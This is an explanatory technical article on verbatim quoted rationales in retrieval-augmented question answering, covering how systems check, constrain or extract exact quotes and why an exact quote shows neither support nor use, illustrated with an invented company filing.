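# Verbatim Quotes as Explanations in Question Answering over Retrieved Documents

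## What a verbatim rationale is and what it could show

A verbatim rationale, or quoted rationale, is a set of exact quotations that a question-answering system gives to justify its answer. The systems that produce such rationales combine a search engine with a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to write fluent continuations of the text it receives. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists uses in medical question answering, legal drafting and summarizing financial reports. In such work, someone has to decide whether to rely on the answer, and an exact quotation is an obvious thing to ask for because anyone who has the document can find the words. But a genuine quotation may be irrelevant to the answer, and even if it is relevant, the model may have reached its answer some other way.

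### From documents to an answer

The technique is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced it in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), using Wikipedia as the document collection. They split the articles into 21 million passages of 100 words each, and a neural network converted each passage into a vector, a list of numbers used to index it. A second network converted each question into a vector of the same kind. The search step scored every passage by the inner product of its vector and the question's, and kept the few with the highest scores (five or ten during training).

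The language model then received the question with a retrieved passage attached, and generated an answer. It did this for each passage separately, and the system added up the results:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y the answer and z a passage. The sum runs over the retrieved passages. p(z | x) is the weight the search step gives a passage, and p(y | x, z) is the probability of the answer given the question and that passage.

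Systems built on today's chat models commonly omit the sum. They put all the retrieved passages, called the retrieved context, into one prompt (the text the model receives before it writes), and the model generates a single answer from it. This is simpler, but it doesn't provide the weight each passage carried at each word of the answer, which a researcher could compute in one variant of the 2020 design.

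### Why the answer alone is hard to trust

A model can be given the right passage and still misread it or make claims that go beyond it. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gave models documents from finance, law, medicine and other fields, and instructed them to answer only from the document. A response counted as accurate if it addressed the request and the document supported every factual claim. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was accurate 74.2% of the time, and GPT-5 was accurate 69.6% of the time. Newer models may do better, and the exact figures deserve caution because the judges were language models that agreed with human raters on only 72% to 76% of a test set. The people who wrote the tasks were told to avoid mathematics and anything that needs expert knowledge, so the difficulty of the questions probably doesn't explain most of the failures.

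A model can also answer without the documents. Training stores a great deal of factual material in a model's parameters, the numerical values that define it, and what the model can state from these alone is its parametric memory. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, the system built by Lewis and colleagues still answered 11.8% of questions correctly on one standard test set. When the system wrote about Hemingway's novels, it gave one passage heavy weight at the word "Sun", then weighted the passages more evenly for the rest of the title. The language model could complete "The Sun" as "The Sun Also Rises" by itself, so a single phrase can start from a document and be finished from parametric memory.

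*Sufficient Context* (2024), a study of later models, reports that the models correctly answered a large portion of questions even when the passages did not contain enough information to answer them. In many other such cases, they gave a wrong answer when they should have declined to answer.

### An invented filing

Suppose that a company's annual filing contains this sentence:

> Net revenue was $412.0 million in fiscal 2025, compared with $386.5 million in fiscal 2024.

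Many pages later there is a separate note:

> Fiscal 2025 net revenue includes $18.0 million from an acquired business.

The system has split the filing into passages, with the sentence and the note in different ones, so a search may well find the sentence without the note. Two people ask the system questions.

| Question | Answer | Quoted rationale |
|---|---|---|
| What was net revenue in fiscal 2025? | $412.0 million | "Net revenue was $412.0 million in fiscal 2025" |
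| How fast did the company's existing businesses grow in fiscal 2025? | 6.6% | "Net revenue was $412.0 million in fiscal 2025, compared with $386.5 million in fiscal 2024" |

Each answer makes one claim, a statement that a reader can check on its own. Its rationale is a single span, an unbroken stretch of the source text.

Exactness means that the quoted words occur in the cited source. Both rationales are exact, and a computer can confirm this with little computation by comparing strings of characters, without understanding revenue. Because the check is literal, a strict comparison would reject "$412 million", even though readers of the filing would accept it.

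A quotation supports a claim if the quoted words, read alone, are enough to establish it. The quotation in the revenue answer does this, provided the reader knows which company's filing it comes from, but the one in the growth answer does not. Total revenue did grow by 6.6% ($25.5 million on $386.5 million), but $18.0 million of the fiscal 2025 figure came from a business the company bought. Without that business, revenue was $394.0 million and growth was 1.9%. The claimed growth rate is therefore more than three times the correct one, even though the quotation is genuine and the arithmetic is correct. The quoted sentence gives a reader no reason to suspect that the note exists.

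In practice, models often cite a real source that does not support the claim. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) required models to cite a source for each factual claim, then checked separately whether the source was right and whether it supported the content. On research questions, with web search switched on, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a faulty reference for 7.0% of claims and unsupported content for 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, the figures were 6.4% and 51.6%. Part of the gap between the two rates arose because the models could not open many of the papers' PDF files. The study also scored claims with citations, so it does not show how claims with checked quotations would have fared.

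A quotation meets the condition of use if the quoted text causally contributed to the answer. Suppose, in the revenue example, that the company is large, that news reports of its results were in the model's training data, and that the model would have answered "$412.0 million" with no filing in the prompt. The model produces the figure from memory and then copies out the sentence that matches. The answer is correct, and the quotation is exact and supports it, but the quoted text did not contribute to the answer. The output is identical to that of a model that took the figure from the filing.

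In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already had the answer and looked for a document that matched. They call the second pattern post-rationalization, and detecting it requires an experiment.

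In *Beyond the Reported Cutoff*, Shah, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could recall the annual revenue of thousands of companies listed in the United States without being given any documents. Llama-3-70B came within 10% of the true figure for 54.17% of companies for 2017, but for only 6.32% for 1995, and it did better on larger companies. A 10% margin is loose. For revenue of $412.0 million, it accepts any answer from $370.8 million to $453.2 million, a range that includes the previous year's revenue. The study therefore shows that models roughly remember many companies' revenue, but not that they can reproduce a filing to the decimal.

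Besides drawing on memory, the model may take its answer from a retrieved source other than the one it quotes. For example, if the context also includes a press release with the same figure, the model might take the number from the release and quote the filing. In a worked example in *ProvenAI* (2026), one cited source only weakly influenced the output, while seven uncited sources each shifted it.

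However, when a document contradicts a model's memory, the model usually follows the document. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a sentence containing a wrong answer before each of 450 factual questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the sentence's answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had first committed to an answer of their own, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and they were lower for well-known facts. These results don't show that the document produced the answer when document and memory agree, as they normally do for a true filing from a well-known company.

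An exact quotation does not establish that the model used the quoted document to produce its answer. Fan and colleagues come close to assuming that it does when they treat a verified quotation as evidence that the model is drawing on that document. The inference is fair for the quotation itself, since a long exact string is unlikely to have come from anywhere else. But the quotation and the answer are separate pieces of output, so the answer may have a different source.

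For this one revenue figure, the difference between support and use probably doesn't matter to a reader, because the quoted sentence settles the question. Wallat and colleagues worry more about legal and medical questions, where the documents are complex and judging whether a passage supports a statement takes expertise. A reader who cannot fully judge support has to rely on the belief that the system used the document to produce its answer.

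### Other ways to justify the same answer

A source marker points to a passage without quoting it, as in "$412.0 million [2]". The prompt in *VeriCite* (2025), which is typical, requires the model to cite at least one passage in every sentence, using bracketed numbers. A program can confirm that passage 2 exists, but the reader has to open it and work out which words matter. A quoted rationale gives the reader those words directly. The prompt in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), a system for questions about research papers, requires the model to copy spans with their original wording, capitalization and punctuation, list them under their source document, and return an empty list for a document with nothing relevant.

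A free-text explanation is the model's own prose about its answer, such as "I took this from the discussion of annual results." It may be clearer to a reader than any quotation, but it contains no quoted text that a program could compare with the filing.

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. For the growth question, a model writing a good one would subtract $18.0 million from $412.0 million and compare the remainder with $386.5 million. Because the steps come first, they can affect the answer, but Wallat and colleagues note that models rely heavily on them for some tasks and produce them only as after-the-fact justification for others. A chain of thought can also contain quotations, and a model can write its quotations before or after it answers.

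### Faithfulness and plausibility

All of these are explanations that a model writes about itself, and researchers judge explanations by two standards that are easy to confuse. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

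Jacovi and Goldberg also show why user satisfaction is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, but they would still learn nothing about how the model reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgment, because a person who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

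This separates the three properties of a quoted rationale. A careful reader can check exactness and support against the filing without knowing anything about the model. Use is part of faithfulness, and the reader cannot check it from the filing. Faithfulness also requires more than use. Suppose the model correctly answers that existing businesses grew by 1.9%, using both the revenue sentence and the note, but quotes only the sentence. The quoted text contributed to the answer, but the explanation omits the note, which the model also relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg would treat this as a matter of degree, since they regard a perfectly faithful explanation as a "unicorn" and ask for graded measures. There is no settled way to make such measurements. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, with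 proxy tests whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

Authors use "faithfulness" in different senses. Some write "answer faithfulness" when they mean only that a cited document supports the statement. Wallat and colleagues define it more strictly for citations, requiring that the document was in the retrieved context, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

### Where extractive rationales came from

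Explaining a prediction with pieces of the input is older than RAG. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) describes a model that predicts star ratings from the text of beer reviews and extracts a rationale for each prediction. For a five-star rating for looks, the rationale might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Earlier researchers had trained models on rationales that people marked by hand, but this model learned without them. One component selected words, another predicted the rating from those words alone, and training rewarded selections that were short, unbroken and sufficient for the prediction. On appearance, 96% of the selected words fell in sentences that human annotators had marked as being about appearance. That figure measures agreement with people, which in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms is plausibility. The argument for faithfulness was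 that the predicting component never saw the rest of the review. By contrast, a chat model that quotes a filing normally has the whole retrieved context available when it writes its answer, as well as its parametric memory.

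## How systems obtain and enforce exact quotes

### Asking for quotes in the prompt

The simplest way to get quotations from a chat model is to ask for them. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, recommends this for documents of more than 20,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes). The guide's example prompt gives the model a privacy policy and tells it to extract exact quotes relevant to two privacy laws, or to write "No relevant quotes found" if there are none. The model must then analyze the policy using only those quotes and refer to them by number. A prompt in *Aligning Extraction and Generation for Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also has the model extract text before answering. The model lists the sentences it needs, or returns an empty list, and then answers from the list or returns "No Answer".

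If a prompt asks for supporting quotes but doesn't allow the model to return none, a model that has no suitable passage can only fail to follow the instruction, present an irrelevant passage as support or make one up.

Anthropic's guide also describes the reverse order. The model drafts a press release, then looks for a direct quote to support each claim and deletes any claim for which it finds none. This may be a good way to edit a draft, but it is post-rationalization by design, since the quotes cannot have helped produce claims the model had already written.

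Quotes written before the answer can influence it, because a language model generates each token from all the text before it. But the rest of the document is still in the prompt, and the model may rely on it even if told to answer from the quotes. A second pass avoids this by having a separate model call answer with only the quotes in its prompt. A model that reasons at length before replying may also have settled on its answer before it writes the first quote.

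A prompt alone cannot guarantee exact quotes. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) gave DeepMind's Gopher model several worked examples in its prompt and still found it hard to get verbatim quotes, especially long ones. Current models are probably much better at copying, but a developer who needs exact wording still has to check the quotes.

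### Checking the quote against the source

A program can check the quotes after the model has finished. The version below supports three rules. The character-for-character rule requires the quote to match the source exactly. The normalized rule ignores differences that don't affect meaning, such as line breaks and curly quotation marks. The elided rule ignores them too, and lets the quote skip text where it has an ellipsis.

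```
function check_quote(quote, source, rule):
    if rule is "normalized" or "elided":
        quote  = normalize(quote)
        source = normalize(source)

    if rule is "elided":
        pieces = the parts of quote between ellipses, trimmed
    else:
        pieces = [quote]

    if pieces is empty or any piece is empty:
        return FAIL

    position = 0
    for each piece in pieces:
        start = find(piece, in source, from position)
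        if start is NOT_FOUND:
            return FAIL
        position = start + length(piece)

    return PASS
```

If a quote fails, the system can drop it, ask the model to try again or withhold the answer.

Some developers instead use fuzzy similarity, scoring how alike two strings are and accepting any quote that scores above a threshold. Python's standard difflib library, for example, divides twice the number of matching characters by the total number of characters in both strings. Suppose the invented filing also contains the sentence "The company did not pay a dividend in fiscal 2025." The table shows the results of applying all four rules to some defective quotes. The similarity scores compare each quote, without normalization, with the passage it was meant to copy.

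| Quote | Character-for-character | Normalized | Elided | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Net revenue was $412.0 million in fiscal 2025", with a line break before "million" | Fail | Pass | Pass | 0.98 |
| "Net revenue was $421.0 million in fiscal 2025" | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0.98 |
| "The company did pay a dividend in fiscal 2025." | Fail | Fail | Fail | 0.96 |
| "The company did [...] pay a dividend in fiscal 2025." | Fail | Fail | Pass | 0.92 |

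The harmless line break and the wrong revenue figure get the same score, so no threshold can separate them. Raising the threshold doesn't help much. A quote of n characters with one wrong digit scores 1 − 1/n, so a quote of 100 characters or more passes even at 0.99.

In *Models for minimalist RAG*, Subramanian, Gungor and Elango (2026) use difflib to assess the quotes of B1ade, a small model for answering from retrieved passages. Their code labels a quote "exact" at a similarity of 0.8 or more and "partial" at 0.5 or more. It compares the quote with the whole passage, so a short quote scores lower even if every word is correct. If the passage is the single revenue sentence of 91 characters, the correct 45-character quote "Net revenue was $412.0 million in fiscal 2025" scores 0.66 and is labeled "partial". The full sentence with "$421.0" in place of "$412.0" scores 0.99 and is labeled "exact".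 A perfect quote reaches 0.8 only if it covers at least two thirds of the passage. The reported share of accurate quotes for B1ade, 38.8%, is therefore a poor measure of how many were verbatim.

Normalization can also let an incorrect quote pass. Menick and colleagues ignored capitalization when they checked quotes during training, which is mostly harmless. Removing punctuation is riskier in a financial document. It turns both "$412.0" and "$41.20" into "4120", and it strips the parentheses that mark a negative number, so a loss of (18.0) matches a gain of 18.0.

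Ellipses are harder to police because people use them legitimately. One of the example quotes that Menick and colleagues put in their prompts reads "The balance sheet [...] best demonstrates the basic accounting equation". In the source, two sentence breaks separate those pieces, and the subject of "best demonstrates" is "This statement". The splice happens to preserve the meaning. In the dividend example, it reverses the meaning, although every piece is genuine and in the right order. A strict system can require the model to give each piece as a separate quote, or it can show the reader the omitted words.

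### Converted files, tables and repeated sentences

All of these rules compare the quote with a text file, often one that a program has extracted from a PDF. A PDF records where characters sit on a page, so the program has to work out the reading order, rejoin words split across lines and separate the footnotes from the text. If it drops the decimal point from "$412.0", the quote "$4120" passes even the strictest check.

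Conversion can also remove material. *ACL-Verbatim*, the system for research papers, converts PDFs to a plain-text format that replaces most figures and some formulas with placeholders, so no quote can include the originals. The system also adds the section title to the start of each passage, which helps search. A quote that runs from the title into the passage would match the converted file exactly but might not appear as continuous text in the PDF.

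Tables are hard to quote usefully even when they are converted correctly. A row such as "Net revenue 412.0 386.5" may be an exact quote, but it leaves out the years, which are in the column headings, and the words "in millions", which are somewhere above them. *ACL-Verbatim* avoids splitting a table between passages, so the model at least receives the headings with the figures. But the annotators of its test set were told to highlight a relevant table's caption, so an extraction that matches theirs can be a caption with no figures in it.

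A quote can also match more than one place in a document. Suppose a filing says "Revenue increased 6% from the prior year" about two divisions. The pseudocode above accepts the quote without identifying which division it refers to, so a link to the first match may take the reader to the wrong one. The check should return every match, or the model should identify the passage along with the quote.

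### Constraining the model while it writes

A system can prevent the model from writing an inexact quote, rather than rejecting the quote afterwards. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks a token based on those probabilities. Constrained decoding sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero before the software picks.

GopherCite, a version of Gopher that Menick and colleagues built to support each answer with a quote, enforces exact quotes as it generates text. It writes a claim, then the title of a document, then the quote, with special markers between the parts. A small program uses the markers to track which part the model is writing and restrict the tokens it can choose. The program allows any token in the claim, only the titles of documents in the context in the title, and only tokens that keep the quote an unbroken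 stretch of the source.

Take the revenue sentence as the only source, and treat each word or figure as one token.

| Quote so far | What the model may write next |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Any word or figure in the sentence |
| "Net revenue was" | "$412.0", or the marker that ends the quote |
| "Net revenue was $412.0 million in fiscal" | "2025", or the end marker |
| "million in fiscal" | "2025" or "2024", or the end marker |

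After "Net revenue was", the model might give the transposed figure "$421.0" a substantial probability. The program sets that probability to zero, so the figure cannot appear in the quote. The program has to track the whole quote, not just the last few words, because either year could follow "in fiscal" alone, as the third and fourth rows show.

If the code is correct, the constraint guarantees an exact quote. Menick and colleagues had only a prototype of the constraint, and they still needed to penalize wrong quotes when they trained the model. An exact quote can also be very misleading. In the dividend sentence, "pay a dividend in fiscal 2025" is an unbroken span, so any correct implementation would allow it.

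Software needs a fast way to find the permitted tokens. A common choice is a prefix tree, or trie, in which each path from the root spells out a permitted string and the branches at any point are the permitted next tokens. *From RAG to RICHES* (2024) uses a compressed index called an FM-index, which finds the continuations of any stretch of text in a document collection, in time that doesn't grow with the collection's size.

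Many developers already use a simpler constraint that forces a model's output into a fixed format, such as a form with a "quote" field. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) points out that a grammar written in advance can enforce the format but not the copying, because what counts as a correct copy depends on the input. The paper's method works on bytes, the units in which a computer stores characters, instead of tokens, so a span can start or end in the middle of a token. This matters if the tokenizer has merged a number with the symbol next to it.

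Constrained decoding also distorts which quote the model selects. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this bias and the inefficiency of the prefix tree as the two main weaknesses of the usual approach. An example with made-up probabilities shows how the bias arises. The model is about to quote a passage to answer the question about the growth of existing businesses. The context contains the revenue sentence, which starts with "Net", and the note about the acquired business, which starts with "Fiscal".

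- The model gives "Net" a probability of 0.6. After "Net revenue" it would most like to write "grew", which is not in the filing, and gives the correct word "was" only 0.1. Without any constraint, it would reproduce the revenue sentence with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.
- It gives "Fiscal" a probability of 0.4 and would then follow the wording of the note with probability 0.9. That makes 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36.

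Among genuine quotes, the model gives the note six times the probability of the revenue sentence. But the program applies the constraint one token at a time. It permits both openings, so the model writes "Net" 60% of the time, and after "Net revenue" the program allows only "was". The system therefore quotes the revenue sentence in 60% of cases and leaves out the note that the reader needs.

GopherCite also writes its answer before its quote, sampling the answer from P(answer | question, documents) and the quote from P(quote | answer, question, documents). The choice of quote therefore cannot affect the answer. Menick and colleagues say that their method does not try to guarantee that the evidence faithfully describes why the model made the claim.

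### Returning positions and copying the text

A system can also have the model return a quote's location instead of writing the quote, and ordinary software then copies the text from that location. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature of this kind. The software splits each document into sentences, the model writes its answer with citations in an internal format, and the software converts each citation into a location and the text there.

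For a plain-text document, a citation gives the location as a pair of character positions. Counting starts at zero and the end position is not included, so if the invented filing began with the revenue sentence, a citation to that sentence would run from 0 to 91. For a PDF, the reader gets the cited text and a range of pages. Developers can also supply their own blocks of text, which are cited by block number. This would suit a table, since each row could be a block that repeats the column headings, though the quote would then be the developer's version of the row.

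The model never spells out the quote, so it cannot transpose digits in it. It also can't drop a "not" from the middle of a sentence, because the smallest unit it can cite in plain text or a PDF is a whole sentence. As a result, the quotes contain more than they need to. The citation for fiscal 2025 revenue, for example, also includes the fiscal 2024 figure.

Anthropic once described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents, but the current documentation omits this phrase. A valid pointer may still lead to the wrong sentence. The model also writes the text of its answer freely, so it can state revenue of $421.0 million and cite a sentence that gives $412.0 million.

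The feature also does not guarantee a citation. According to the documentation, prompting only for structured data may produce few or no citations, so developers should check that each field has one. The model cannot cite scanned PDFs without extractable text. Developers can also give the model a title and background information for each document, which it reads but cannot cite. If the model relies on that background to identify the company or year a document covers, the answer may depend on text that citations cannot show.

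Anthropic (2025) promised that the feature would let the model reference "the exact sentences and passages it uses to generate responses". The design ensures that the quoted sentences are exact, but it does not show that the model used them to generate its response.

### Building the answer out of extracted text

VerbatimRAG also removes the freely written answer. Kovács, Schmitt and Recski built the original version for a competition on answering questions from clinical notes (*KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025*, 2025). It has since become a general software package. After retrieval, an extractor selects exact spans from the passages, and a template arranges them into an answer with citations (KR Labs, *Verbatim RAG*).

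The extractor can be a large language model prompted to return spans, in which case KR Labs has the software verify that every span exists in the original text. It can also be a much smaller classifier, such as the 150-million-parameter one in *ACL-Verbatim*. The classifier reads the question and a passage together and labels each token as evidence or not. The software then converts runs of evidence tokens into character positions and copies the text between them, which makes the quotes exact, as in Anthropic's feature.

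The software then discards any span of fewer than 10 characters, so it would delete a span consisting only of "$412.0". It also merges neighboring spans that are at most 20 characters apart. The merged span includes the text in between, so the quote stays exact.

A static template is fixed text with slots for the spans, and filling it requires no language model. KR Labs' *Verbatim-RAG Demo* combines a static template with the small classifier, so no large language model runs when a user asks a question. In the original system, a language model drafts a template for each question and the software fills it with extracted sentences. Because the model writes the connecting words, they can be false even when the quote is exact. For example, a template could introduce the revenue sentence with the false claim "Existing businesses grew strongly."

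Even the static version can mislead by quoting selectively, for instance by showing the revenue sentence without the note about the acquisition. It also can't do arithmetic, so it suits questions whose answers are already written down. The correct growth rate of 1.9% appears nowhere in the invented filing, so a static template can only show the revenue sentence and the note together and leave the reader to calculate the rate.

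A static template largely closes the gap between the quotations and the answer, because the quotations are the answer. However, it is still unknown why the extractor picked those quotations. For example, a large language model that learned a company's revenue in training could search the passage for that figure.

### Training models to quote

Training can make a model more inclined to quote. Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to reproduce text from Wikipedia. They measured quoting by taking every run of 25 consecutive characters in a response and calculating the share of runs that occur in a trusted collection:

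QUIP(x) = (25-character runs of x that occur in the collection) / (all 25-character runs of x)

For each question, the researchers sampled several responses from the model and picked two of similar length, one of which quoted clearly more than the other. They then trained the model to favor the one that quoted more, using a standard algorithm called direct preference optimization. This required no human labeling. On questions that people had typed into Google, the quoting score of Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 34.9% to 54.5%. Telling the original model to use only information attributable to Wikipedia raised the score to just 36.2%. Sampling 32 responses and keeping the one with the highest score gave 50.4%, but took much more computation per question.

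A small error can lower this score far more than it lowers difflib's. The 45-character revenue quote contains 21 runs of 25 characters. Changing "$412.0" to "$421.0" breaks 20 of them, so if the filing were the entire collection, the score would fall to about 5%, compared with a difflib similarity of 0.98. But the score doesn't show whether neighboring runs come from the same document, and a score of 54.5% means nearly half of the runs in a response still need checking by other means.

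More importantly for question answering over retrieved documents, Zhang and colleagues' models receive no passages and quote Wikipedia from what they memorized in pre-training. That may be useful for general knowledge, but such a model cannot quote a company filing published after its training data was collected.

GopherCite's training used retrieved documents. Menick and colleagues trained the model on 5,151 answers that human raters considered plausible and supported by their quotes. After this, the model copied its quotes perfectly about 75% of the time without any constraint. They then trained it further with a reward that predicted human preferences, minus a penalty for wrong quotes and other formatting errors. For the longer answers among the initial examples, Gopher wrote only the claim, and a program then attached the most similar fragments of the web page as evidence, so the evidence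 played no part in producing the claim. These examples taught the model what a supported answer looks like.

Models sometimes quote without being rewarded for it. Subramanian and colleagues rewarded B1ade only for answers that resembled the reference answer, yet it used phrases such as "according to the passage" in 42.4% of its responses, compared with 36.9% of its training examples. They call this emergent attribution, but the evidence that training caused it is fairly weak, since Qwen-1.5B used such phrases in 40.9% of its responses without this training.

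### What each design guarantees

Several of these methods can guarantee that a quote is exact, but none guarantees that the quote supports the answer. They also don't guarantee that the system used the quote to produce the answer, except in the narrow sense that a fully extractive answer consists of its quotes. In the exactness column, "exact" means that the quote matches the text file the system works from, which may differ from the original document.

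| Method | Exactness | Support | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting for quotes | No | No | No, though quotes written before the answer can influence it |
| String check after generation | Yes, for quotes that pass a character-for-character check; with ellipses, only for each piece | No | No |
| Constrained decoding | Yes, if the code is correct | No; the quote can start just after a "not" | No; GopherCite writes the answer first |
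| Positions, with software copying the text | Yes | No; the position can be valid but irrelevant | No |
| Extracted spans in a static template | Yes, if software copies or verifies the spans | No; the extractor can miss a qualification | Only in that the spans are the answer; the reason for selecting them is unknown |
| Training to quote | No, though exact quotes become more frequent | No, though the reward can favor it | No |

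## What theory requires of a faithful extracted rationale

A system can stop a model from relying on unquoted text by hiding that text before the model answers. Researchers developed this idea for text classifiers, which choose between a few fixed labels, and most of the results below come from them. These classifiers are far smaller than today's chat models, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest, but the arguments about what hiding text can prove apply to any model.

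### Selecting first, then predicting

In a select-then-predict design, a selector reads the whole input and outputs a mask, which marks each word as 1 (keep) or 0 (hide). A predictor then makes the prediction from the kept words alone. The beer-review model that Lei and colleagues built works this way. For a review x with true rating y and a mask z, the training cost is:

cost(z, x, y) = ‖pred(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

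The first term is the squared error of the rating the predictor gives from the kept words alone. The second adds λ₁ for every kept word. The third adds λ₂ whenever the mask switches between keeping and hiding, so one span in the middle of a review adds 2λ₂ and two separate spans add 4λ₂. Training adjusts the selector and the predictor together to minimize the expected loss, which is the average over all masks the selector might draw, weighted by their probabilities.

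That average is impossible to compute directly, because the reviews are about 145 words long on average and a text of that length has 2¹⁴⁵ possible masks, or roughly 4 × 10⁴³. Lei and colleagues therefore drew a few masks at a time, scored them, and adjusted the selector to make the better ones more likely. This is a noisy way to learn, since a sensible selection can score badly simply because the predictor hasn't yet learned to use it.

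Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, measured how much this design's performance varies between training runs. They trained a version of it five times to label sentences as positive or negative, changing only the random starting point. Its F1 score, a measure of classification quality with a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.49 to 0.83. The model also tended to end up selecting either the whole text or none of it.

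Their alternative, FRESH, avoids joint training by splitting the work into three steps:

1. A support model learns to classify the full text. After that, it serves only to give each word an importance score, for example from its attention weights, the numbers that control how much each word draws on the others.
2. An extractor turns the scores into a selection. It keeps either the k highest-scoring words or the unbroken run of k words with the highest total.
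3. A separate classifier learns the task from the extracted text, and sees nothing else when it makes a prediction.

The best version of FRESH scored between 0.80 and 0.82 on the same sentences, compared with about 0.90 for a model that read them in full. On movie reviews, it kept 30% of the text and scored 0.94, against 0.95 for the full text. *UNIREX* (Chan, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2022) observes that select-then-predict models such as FRESH typically perform worse than ordinary ones, because the predictor can't see the full input and the two parts are hard to train together.

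The importance scores in the first step don't have to be faithful. Jain and colleagues claim faithfulness only for the final classifier, arguing that no words outside the rationale can have contributed to its prediction. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give rationales, likewise call such designs "inherently faithful", as long as the selector and predictor are independent.

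This guarantee rules out the hidden text as a direct source of the prediction, but it doesn't establish that the predictor used the visible text. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, built a related model that makes a separate prediction from each sentence of a document and keeps the one with the highest confidence. They included a prediction made without any sentence, because a model can get some items right from the wording of the question or claim alone. They also note that selecting a sentence doesn't show whether all of its content mattered.

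### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The guarantee doesn't cover a chat model that answers with the full context in its prompt. For models that see the whole input, DeYoung and colleagues measure how the probability of an answer changes when part of the input is missing:

sufficiency = p(answer | full context) − p(answer | rationale only)

comprehensiveness = p(answer | full context) − p(answer | context without the rationale)

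The names are confusing because a good rationale has a *low* sufficiency score but a *high* comprehensiveness score. If the model relied on the rationale, its confidence should stay high when it is given only the rationale and fall when the rationale is removed.

Take the revenue question about the invented filing, with made-up probabilities for the answer "$412.0 million".

| Retrieved text in the prompt | Probability of the answer |
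|---|---|
| Full context | 0.92 |
| Quoted sentence only | 0.88 |
| Full context without the quoted sentence | 0.85 |

Sufficiency is 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04, and comprehensiveness is 0.92 − 0.85 = 0.07. The model's confidence falls only slightly when it is given just the quote, so the quote is enough for the answer. Its confidence also falls only slightly when the quote is removed, so the model depends little on it.

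Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model was more confident in its answer without the rationale, which would be odd if the rationale were the reason for that answer.

DeYoung and colleagues designed the scores for classifiers. A language model's probability for an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so removing text can lower the probability of "$412.0 million" just by making "$412 million" more likely. Anyone applying the scores to free-form answers should first group answers that mean the same thing.

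A good sufficiency score can also mislead, because it measures how the model behaves rather than whether the quoted words support the answer. A model that has memorized the company's revenue might give the answer a probability of 0.88 when its prompt contains only a sentence about dividends. Sufficiency would still be 0.04, even though the quote has nothing to do with revenue.

DeYoung and colleagues report scores for randomly selected words as a baseline. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, selecting words by their attention weights gave a sufficiency of 0.122 and a comprehensiveness of 0.037, while random words gave 0.122 and 0.034. Without the baseline, a reader might have taken the attention scores as modest evidence of faithfulness. LIME, which perturbs the input many times and fits a simple model to the results, did much better, with a sufficiency of 0.014 and a comprehensiveness of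 0.212.

### When the same fact appears twice

If a document repeats itself, a low comprehensiveness score does not show that the rationale was uninfluential, contrary to what DeYoung and colleagues suggest. Glockner and colleagues give an example from FEVER in which the claim to check is that Joan Crawford had four marriages. One sentence of the source states that she married four times, and the next that her first three marriages ended in divorce and the last with her husband's death. Either sentence alone confirms the claim, so removing one may barely change the prediction.

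Financial filings repeat their main figures all the time. A revenue total can appear in the income statement, in management's discussion and in a summary table. In the worked example, at least three different histories could produce the probability of 0.85 without the quote:

- The model normally takes the figure from the quoted sentence, and switches to the summary table when the sentence is gone.
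- It took the figure from the summary table all along and merely quoted the sentence.
- It remembers the figure from training and needs neither.

The quote contributed to the answer only in the first case, but the score is the same in all three. Deleting every statement of the figure would show whether the answer came from memory or from the document, but not whether it came from the sentence or the table, because both would be removed.

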